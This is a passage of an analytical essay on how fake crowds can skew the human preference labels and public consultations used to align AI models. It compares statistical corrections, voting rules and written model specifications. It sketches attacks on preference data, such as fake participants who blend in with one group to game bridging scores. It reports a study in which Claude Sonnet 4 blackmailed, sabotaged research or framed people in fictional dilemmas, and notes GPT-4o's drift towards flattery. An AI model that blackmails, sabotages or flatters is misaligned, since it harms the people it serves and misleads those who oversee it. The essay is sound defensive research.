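In the second row, the fitted model attributes the whole 30-point difference to the feed, although 20 points of it existed beforehand. The correction is therefore three times as large as it should be. In the third row, where the operator targeted opponents of A, the feed appears to have reduced support for A, and the correction makes the error worse.

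Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, found that strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the campaign's posts as Democrats or independents did. Simply comparing people who saw the posts with people who didn't would have attributed to the campaign opinions that many of these Republicans already held. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, argue that this problem is general. Friends may act alike because they influence each other or because similar people become friends, and researchers cannot separate the two by observation without strong assumptions.

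*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) used an experiment on Facebook to measure how large the error can be. The site randomly hid some posts in which a user's friends shared a link, which made it possible to measure how much seeing such a post raised the user's chance of sharing the link too. A naive comparison of people who had and had not seen such posts overstated the effect by 320%, to about four times its true size. Adjusting for age, sex and similar traits barely reduced the bias. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias, and a model using more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%.

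That is encouraging for a developer who has raters' earlier judgments on similar questions, but less so for a new road scheme. Eckles and Bakshy advise caution about rare or new behaviour.

### What would identify the feed's effect

Random exposure is the most reliable solution. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers behind the fake-upvote experiment, explains in a blog post that the finding required random assignment. Without it, a comment may have a high score because it is a good comment. A developer can't randomize a hostile operator's feed, but could estimate β from an experiment on consenting raters. The estimate might not apply to people who saw the real feed for months, and the developer would still need to know how many people had seen it.

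A change to a platform's display can work almost like an experiment. Di Lizia studied reviews on the games site Steam before and after it changed what it showed reviewers. Before the change, a 10% higher average rating was associated with a 5.4% higher chance of a positive review. Afterwards, the figure was 2.8%. Because the display changed for reasons unrelated to any particular game, the drop is good evidence that reviewers had been following the average.

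Judgments from before and after a campaign can also help. In the second row of the table, support rose from 50% to 60% among exposed raters and stayed at 30% among the others. The difference between those changes is ten points, which is the correct estimate. Eady and colleagues used this approach with 1,496 Twitter users whom they had first surveyed in April 2016. They found no detectable link between exposure and changes in opinion, and for all but one of the 18 measures they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

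The approach assumes that, without the campaign, opinion would have changed equally in both groups. Eady and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong. If the residents who follow street politics had also read an honest traffic report that moved them five points, the comparison would attribute fifteen points to the feed, including the five from the report. The approach also requires a survey taken before anyone knew there would be a campaign.

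### How many independent opinions the labels contain

A developer who cannot estimate β can at least avoid treating a thousand similar answers as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. The formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to clusters of raters also works for a whole group. If every pair of n raters has a correlation of r, the effective number of independent judgments is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

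The formula follows from the variance of an average. Correlation makes that variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be for n independent judgments, so the average is only as precise as one from n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters. With 1,000 raters and a correlation of 0.05, this effective number is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. With 10,000 raters it would still be about 20, because it can never exceed 1/r. The idea predates RLHF. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits Clemen and Winkler with working out the equivalent number of independent experts in 1985.

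A possible campaign can produce a correlation of 0.05 between raters' answers. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a feed reached every rater and raised the share preferring one answer from 40% to 64%. The raters' answers then have a correlation of about 0.06, because the same unknown event affects them all. If the possible shift is ten points, the correlation is only 0.01, but even then no number of raters can provide more information than about 100 independent ones.

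The adjustment changes how confident the developer should be. With 1,000 independent raters, a result of 52% for A has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With 20, the margin is about 22 points, so the labels hardly show which reply is ahead. But the best estimate stays at 52% and does not move back towards 40%, because a correlation measures how much raters vary together, not which way someone pushed them.

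Most of the recent measurements concern AI judges, whose errors researchers can check against known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine language models from seven families provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges on a reading task. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability should have been right about 94% of the time. Established methods for combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even when they could set the weights using the correct answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that asking one model the same question ten times provided as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

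Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in preference data. Ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and ignoring their shared errors made an insignificant difference appear significant in up to 28% of comparisons. They also tested a rule that ranks comparisons by how independent the agreeing judges are. Under this rule, eight agreeing judges score 2.83 if their errors are independent and 1.33 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Two independent judges score 1.41, slightly more than the eight correlated ones.

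However, when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, a single measured correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable. A feed that reached only one vendor's raters might have a similar effect. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a small set of trusted labels to choose a voting rule. For the street, those labels would have to come from people known to be free of the feed's influence, which brings back the problem of identifying them.

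### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Another way to discount a crowd is to ask each person what the crowd will say. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It scores the prediction for accuracy and the answer by

log(actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

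If 40% of people choose A when everyone predicted 30%, choosing A scores log(40/30), or 0.29, and choosing B scores log(60/70), or −0.15. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others think it is, so they expect it to be chosen more often than the average prediction. Prelec proved that a person who expects others to answer truthfully, and to predict as ideal reasoners would, gets the highest expected score by also answering truthfully.

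*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose an answer. Its "surprisingly popular" rule selects whichever answer gets more support than people predicted. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly say yes, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. Support for "yes" therefore falls short of the average prediction, and the rule correctly picks "no".

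Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others' answers would split fairly evenly. People might well predict a near-even split on a street closure too, which would limit how much the rule could help.

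The rule seems promising against synthetic consensus, because a fake crowd should raise people's estimates of support for A. None of these experiments included a fake crowd, so what follows is an inference from how the rule works. Suppose half the raters have seen a feed, and only the other half predict the vote correctly. In the original street example, raters who saw the feed might predict 70% support for A while the others predict 40%. The table shows this case and two others.

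| What the feed does | Actual share for A | Average predicted share for A | Answer the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the closure and wins votes for it | 52% | 55% | B |
| Praises the closure in a town where 60% already want it, and changes no votes | 60% | 70% | B |
| Makes the closure look unpopular | 35% | 30% | A |

In the first case, the rule undoes the operator's work. In the second, an honest majority loses because the feed made it look even larger. The third case shows how an operator who knew the rule could exploit it by filling the feed with invented residents who oppose the closure. Exposed raters then predict 20% support, but their actual support drops only from 40% to 30%, so A wins because its support is higher than predicted.

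Prelec and colleagues warn about a more direct attack, in which someone submits a dishonestly low prediction for the answer they favour, and suggest using the truth serum's payments to discourage it. Payments would not help with the third case, because the deceived raters are reporting what they really expect. The proof behind the rule also assumes that people understand how votes would divide if each answer were correct, and a fake crowd damages that understanding.

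A more basic doubt is whether the rule should be used for preferences at all. A minority who know the capital of Pennsylvania have information the majority lacks, but a minority who want the street closed may just want something different. The rule is suited to a factual question, such as whether traffic would move to the side roads, but poorly suited to deciding how much quiet is worth.

### Methods built for noisy or dishonest labels

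Many training methods tolerate bad preference labels. Whether one would help here depends on what it assumes about how the labels went wrong.

**Random flips.** Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version that assumes each label had the same known chance, ε, of being flipped. For a single pair, its correction amounts to

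corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 0.2, a 52% share for A becomes 53.3%. The correction assumes that random errors pulled the share towards 50%, so it moves the share away from 50% and enlarges the majority that the feed created. When B is still ahead, with A at 45%, the same correction lowers A to 41.7%, which is close to the true 40% only by luck.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives further evidence that random flips are a comparatively mild problem. The trend its theory predicts still held after noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

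**Flips unrelated to the content.** *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) offers a method that does not need equal error rates in both directions, and proves that it improves the model when data is unlimited. But the proof assumes that the chance of an error does not depend on the particular comparison, and the paper acknowledges that in real preference data it often does. The assumption fails for the street feed, which affects comparisons about streets but not those about poetry.

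*PORT* (2026) reviews methods that give less weight to preference pairs with signs of corruption or that limit the influence of outliers. These methods could work against a few careless raters. But when a campaign has persuaded many people, influenced labels agree with much of the data, and the outliers may come from residents who never saw the feed.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test closer to the street example. Besides flipping labels at random, the researchers flipped them according to reply length, creating a bias towards shorter replies. Their method, which reduces the weight of comparisons that seem fragile during training, beat other robust methods on both kinds of error. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew that the preference for short replies was artificial. A method that weakened every strong pattern in favour of street closures would also weaken a sincere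 preference for them.

Other methods assume an adversary can change any labels, up to a fixed fraction of the data. This assumption suits the feed better because it allows for changes that all go in the same direction. A ten-point shift among half of the raters changes only 5% of the labels. But knowing this limit is not enough to recover the original majority on a close question. If option A has 52% of the labels and up to 5% of all labels could have been changed, A's original share could be from 47% to 57%.

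*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to steer the model. It proves that one such rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. Under a strategyproof method, no rater can gain by misreporting, but the paper also proves that any such method with k raters achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof method must either obey one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

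Under further assumptions, they can do better by estimating each rater's preferences separately and combining them with a median. Suppose five raters value A over B by −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 3 points. The median is −0.5, so B wins. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 30, the average rises from 0.1 to 5.5, but the median stays at −0.5. If a feed instead raises the first three raters by one point each, the median becomes 0.5 and A wins. The median protects against a few people who exaggerate, but not against a sincere change of mind among the people in the middle. Rosa reports her preference honestly, so a method that rewards honesty will still record the influenced preference.

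### Whether deceived people should have less say

Discounting influenced preferences gives people less say because someone deceived them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 raters saw the feed, 50 of them chose A because of it, and the developer gives every exposed rater half a vote. A's share falls from 45% to 43.3%, which removes only a third of the operator's five-point gain. The other 450 exposed raters also lose half their vote, though they would have given the same answer anyway.

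A defender of discounting can reply that full weight is not neutral either. Those 50 changed votes affect the result as much as if the operator had rewritten 50 ballots, and this harms the residents who want the street open. This is a serious point, but influence alone does not justify a discount. A campaigner who changed 50 minds with an honest traffic survey would have had the same effect on the count, and nobody would discount those votes. The deception justifies the correction, so the developer needs evidence that the feed was fake as well as evidence that it changed votes.

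The surprisingly popular rule departs further from equal say, since it can let 35% of raters outvote 65%. According to PsyPost, Seung considers the method elitist because it tries to identify people with expert knowledge, but still democratic because it doesn't assume who they are. This defence is reasonable when the question is one people can be expert in. It would not satisfy residents who were the majority in a vote about their own street and lost because they had correctly predicted they would be the majority.

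The objection is weaker against an exposure term than against half votes. A good estimate of β lets the developer subtract the feed's average effect while giving each group its full share of the result. But the corrected figure estimates what people would have said without the feed, and some of them would now reject it. This seems acceptable when labels serve as evidence, since the developer should then use the best estimate available. Changing the count on raters' behalf is much harder to defend when they are supposed to have authority.

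On those questions, the correction is more useful as a warning. If a plausible value of β would reverse the result, the developer could treat the question as unsettled, tell the raters about the fake accounts and ask them again. If most of them still choose A, their votes should count in full, even though some might never have considered the closure without the feed.

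## Aligning to something other than preferences

Correcting, filtering and discounting are all based on the assumption that a model should do what people prefer, and that the hard part is finding out what they prefer. But if a few invented residents can change what people want, preferences may be the wrong alignment target, in which case cleaner data would not help.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the influence alone. Fake evidence can also change what people believe, and nobody infers that a model should stop aiming at the truth. The argument also has to identify something underlying preferences that a model could aim at instead, as it aims at the facts rather than at people's beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people's values, norms and reasons underlie their preferences, so a developer should treat preferences as evidence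 about them and not as the target.

### Norms for an assistant

When a developer asks which reply better follows the instructions or does less harm, raters judge the replies against a standard instead of reporting what they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already aligns models with such standards, although developers describe it as alignment with preferences. They also doubt that preferences could guide a general-purpose assistant, because preferences change, conflict between contexts and depend on other people. Some of that dependence is part of caring about other people, as when parents want what is good for their children, so a developer could not simply remove it.

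One proposal is to align an assistant with the norms of its role. A good assistant does not assume it knows what a user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision and stays neutral about the answer. It leaves room for the user's values to change but does not manipulate the user, and it may refuse a request that would harm someone else. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but it treats them as information it needs to do its job.

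By these norms, neither reply in the street example is ideal. A better reply would describe the likely effects on traffic, shops and the bus, note what is still unknown, and perhaps suggest a trial weekend. That reply need not change if support for the closure rises by ten points, which is an advantage over methods that have to estimate the rise.

The feed can still change how raters apply the norms. Someone who thinks nearly everyone supports the closure may see equal space for both sides as false balance and sincerely mark the neutral reply down as misleading.

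Somebody also has to decide what the norms are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject adding up everyone's preferences. Most users might enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, for example, but the copyright holders would have a fair objection that doesn't show up in the total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want the people affected by each AI system to negotiate its norms, and they expect people to agree more easily on principles than on a ranking of every outcome.

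Negotiated norms are vulnerable to manufactured social proof because people often accept a rule only if they think others do. Suppose a town is considering a rule that its AI adviser should favour pedestrians. Among residents, 40% would accept the rule regardless of what others think, 40% would accept it only if they believed most others did, and 20% would always refuse. If everyone knows the true level of support, acceptance can stay at 40%. A feed that convinces the middle group that most residents already accept the rule raises acceptance to 80%. The belief is now true, so acceptance can stay at 80% even after the feed stops and a newspaper exposes its operator.

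Hypothetical agreement offers more protection. One version, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, requires a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. The neighbour who has to drive to the clinic has the same objection whether ten people or ten thousand support the closure, so a fake crowd adds nothing to the case against him. But somebody must judge which objections are reasonable, and the same feed may have influenced that person's judgment.

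### What preferences are good for

The strongest defence of preferences is that they let people contradict those who claim to know what is good for them. The residents who wanted the street open because of their bus only had to say so, without persuading an expert on the norms of assistance. If everyone who wrote those norms drove to work, they might never have considered the bus.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for having models follow instructions in a fixed order of priority instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly fear that a single system claiming to optimize everyone's preferences would more likely impose its creators'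 values.

This defence supports listening to people's objections more than it supports maximizing their ratings. A developer can let a resident object to an answer without training the model to minimize objections. People's preferences are a good check on harms they notice, but often miss harms they enjoy. If OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as a warning instead of a reward, the ratings would not have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery, but they might not have exposed it either, because users liked it.

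### Judging how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* still takes people's wants into account but limits how a system may change them. It divides preferences into layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. A system should try to increase people's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, while meeting five conditions. The last column of this table applies each condition to a model used by a resident whom the street feed has already fully persuaded.

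| Condition | Requirement | Possible measure | After the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers do not conflict too much over time | Compare the choices each layer favours | Met, since every layer favours the closure |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, the person would not prefer an available alternative | Ask about regret later | Met, since the resident has no regrets |
| Bounded influence | The system moves preferences only so far from a baseline | Compare randomly assigned users and non-users | Met, since the model did not cause the change |
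| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind preferences do not grow | Score beliefs against known facts | Met, since the error was already there |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain a person's wants are, the more the system keeps options open | Measure how far the person's actions affect what happens next | Has little force, since the resident seems certain |

A model could therefore meet all five conditions while going along with everything the swarm had achieved. The conditions apply only to the model's own influence, so a developer would have to adapt them to cover influence by others.

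Epistemic integrity is the easiest to adapt. Suppose 40% of residents support the closure, but Rosa is 90% sure that most of them do. Beliefs like hers are commonly scored by their squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Rosa's error is 0.9², or 0.81. If she learned about the operator and became only 30% sure, her error would fall to 0.09. The condition as written only forbids making the error worse, so a model that left Rosa's at 0.81 would meet it. *Constructive Alignment* adds that a system may help to reduce such errors where reliable evidence exists. If this were a duty, the model would have to tell Rosa about the operator. But the duty would lapse if the campaign had persuaded most of the town, because her belief would then be true.

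Bounded influence is measurable in principle. The formula adds up the gap between people's preferences with the system and without it at every step. If a model raised support for the closure by ten points, it would use up 10 units of its allowance if the rise lasted one month and 120 if it lasted all year. Counting lasting changes more heavily seems right. A second limit is supposed to restrict how fast preferences shift, but as written it restricts the size of the gap at any moment, so a sudden five-point change and a gradual one count the same. The formula also compares averages, so if a model moved half of its users in a town ten points towards the closure and the other half ten points away, the measured influence would be zero.

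To measure reflective endorsement, a developer could tell people what had influenced them and then ask whether they have regrets, which would give Rosa a chance to object. Coherence is a less promising measure, because a resident torn between wanting quiet and wanting her neighbour to have access to the clinic would score worse than one whose doubts the feed had removed.

The paper reports no experiment. It leaves open how to represent the layers, what baseline to use and how much conflict, regret or influence to tolerate, and it describes these as partly moral choices. The right baseline for a tutoring system, for example, may be a human tutor rather than no teaching at all. Preferences and beliefs are also hidden, so a developer would have to infer them from what people say and do. Developers would still need preference data under this proposal, but they would use it differently.

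### Written principles

A developer can also write down how a model should behave and train it on that text. OpenAI's text is called the Model Spec. The current version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organizes its guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to the role norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

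The Spec also ranks instructions. Users and developers can change its defaults but cannot override its hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. In its March account, OpenAI explained that users can shift some defaults, such as tone, by how they write, but can change truthfulness and objectivity only by explicit instruction. Under such a rule, a user's evident enthusiasm for the closure should not alter what the model reports about traffic.

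Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution of about 20,000 words for its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, to generate data and rank responses.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide evidence that training on principles can work better than training on examples of good behaviour alone. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of it on different data:

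| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Refusals that also explained the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice data was about a twenty-eighth the size of the larger set of refusals, and it did not resemble the test, because the dilemma was the user's rather than the model's. A Claude model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

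Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the refusals with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even less well than the method that reached 15%, and they attribute the result to the preference model's poor grasp of good behaviour in such situations. In these tests, written reasons gave better guidance than learned preferences. But the tests covered a limited set of dilemmas, and none included a fake crowd. A model that has learned not to blackmail anyone might still side with an alleged majority, as some AI judges do.

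Synthetic consensus can also influence a written target through its writers. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to the Spec, dozens have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the result. The company reports that real consensus is often possible, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the reviewers think independently. If 50 reviewers' judgments had a correlation of 0.2, their agreement would provide about as much information as that of five independent people.

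An error in a specification could also spread widely. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values if their specifications differed. An operator might therefore achieve more by influencing one sentence of a specification than by influencing thousands of labels.

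Some principles refer directly to what other people accept. According to Newsroom America, the current Model Spec's value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms. A model that applied this principle faithfully could still be wrong about the norms if invented residents had written much of what it read about those norms.

### Principles drawn from the public

Drafters could ask the public for principles instead of relying on their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite one such method as a step towards the norms they want. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on statements about how it should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes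 on Polis, a platform that groups people by their voting patterns.

The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept the remaining ones with broad support across the groups, and rewrote them as training principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution at the time. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about equally well on language, mathematics and helpfulness.

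The measure of broad support multiplies together the shares of each group that agree, apart from a small adjustment for group size. Suppose 480 of the 600 people in one group support a statement (80%), but only 120 of the 400 in the other do (30%). The score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. An operator then adds 200 fake participants who all vote for the statement:

- If they vote like the first group on everything else, its support rises to 85% and the score to only 0.26, though a simple count would rise from 60% to 67%.
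- If they vote like the second group on everything else, its support rises to 53% and the score to 0.43.
- If they instead form a third group that rejects the statement, the score falls almost to zero.

Multiplying the shares therefore protects against a crude flood of votes but not against agents that first blend in with the opposition, and it gives a fake minority nearly a veto. Recruiting a fixed sample, as this study did, makes both attacks much harder than in an open consultation, but it doesn't prevent a feed from influencing how real participants vote. If the feed raised support by ten points in both groups, the score would rise from 0.24 to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 without any fake votes.

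Surveying more people doesn't solve this. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI. The survey is useful for learning about people's hopes, but all the respondents already used the model their answers might shape.

### Arguing with a written target

Changing the target does not remove the problem, because an operator can also influence norms, drafters and public votes. A written target still has an advantage over a reward model, because people can examine the reasons in it. Suppose a drafter wrote that the model should favour street closures "because most people now support them". Any reader could ask for the survey. A reward model may have learned from the same false belief, but it would only show a score, such as a 0.09-point lead for reply A, with no stated reason that a reader could dispute.

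Drafters could go further and refuse to accept popularity as a reason, except for principles about what people want. An argument about traffic or access to the clinic would then have to be judged on its merits. A drafter persuaded by the feed could still think of other arguments, but other people could check those too.

Publishing the text also lets outsiders see what has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor line by line and objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. A developer who discovered a campaign could make the same comparison and reconsider any principle that changed while the campaign was running, which nobody can do with a reward model's millions of parameters.

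However, people can object without having a say in the decision. OpenAI reports making many changes in response to public feedback, but its own staff approve them, and an operator could fill the feedback forms with invented complaints. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to commit to consulting at least Amanda Askell, who leads its work on Claude's character, and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and to say publicly if it overrides either. That would make changes harder to hide, but the people affected by the model's answers would still have no vote.

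Written reasons are also easier to check when they are specific. Yuval Shany and a co-author observe that Claude's constitution relies mostly on broad standards instead of clear-cut rules, according to the University of Oxford's summary of their article, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A standard such as respect for the community leaves much more to the judgment of whoever applies it, including their impression of what the community thinks, than a rule against describing a majority without an independent survey.

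No such rule can determine how much a quiet street is worth compared with a shorter drive to the clinic. A model that follows good principles can explain that choice to people in the town and warn them about the fake accounts, but a developer who wants to know what the town prefers still has to ask its residents.
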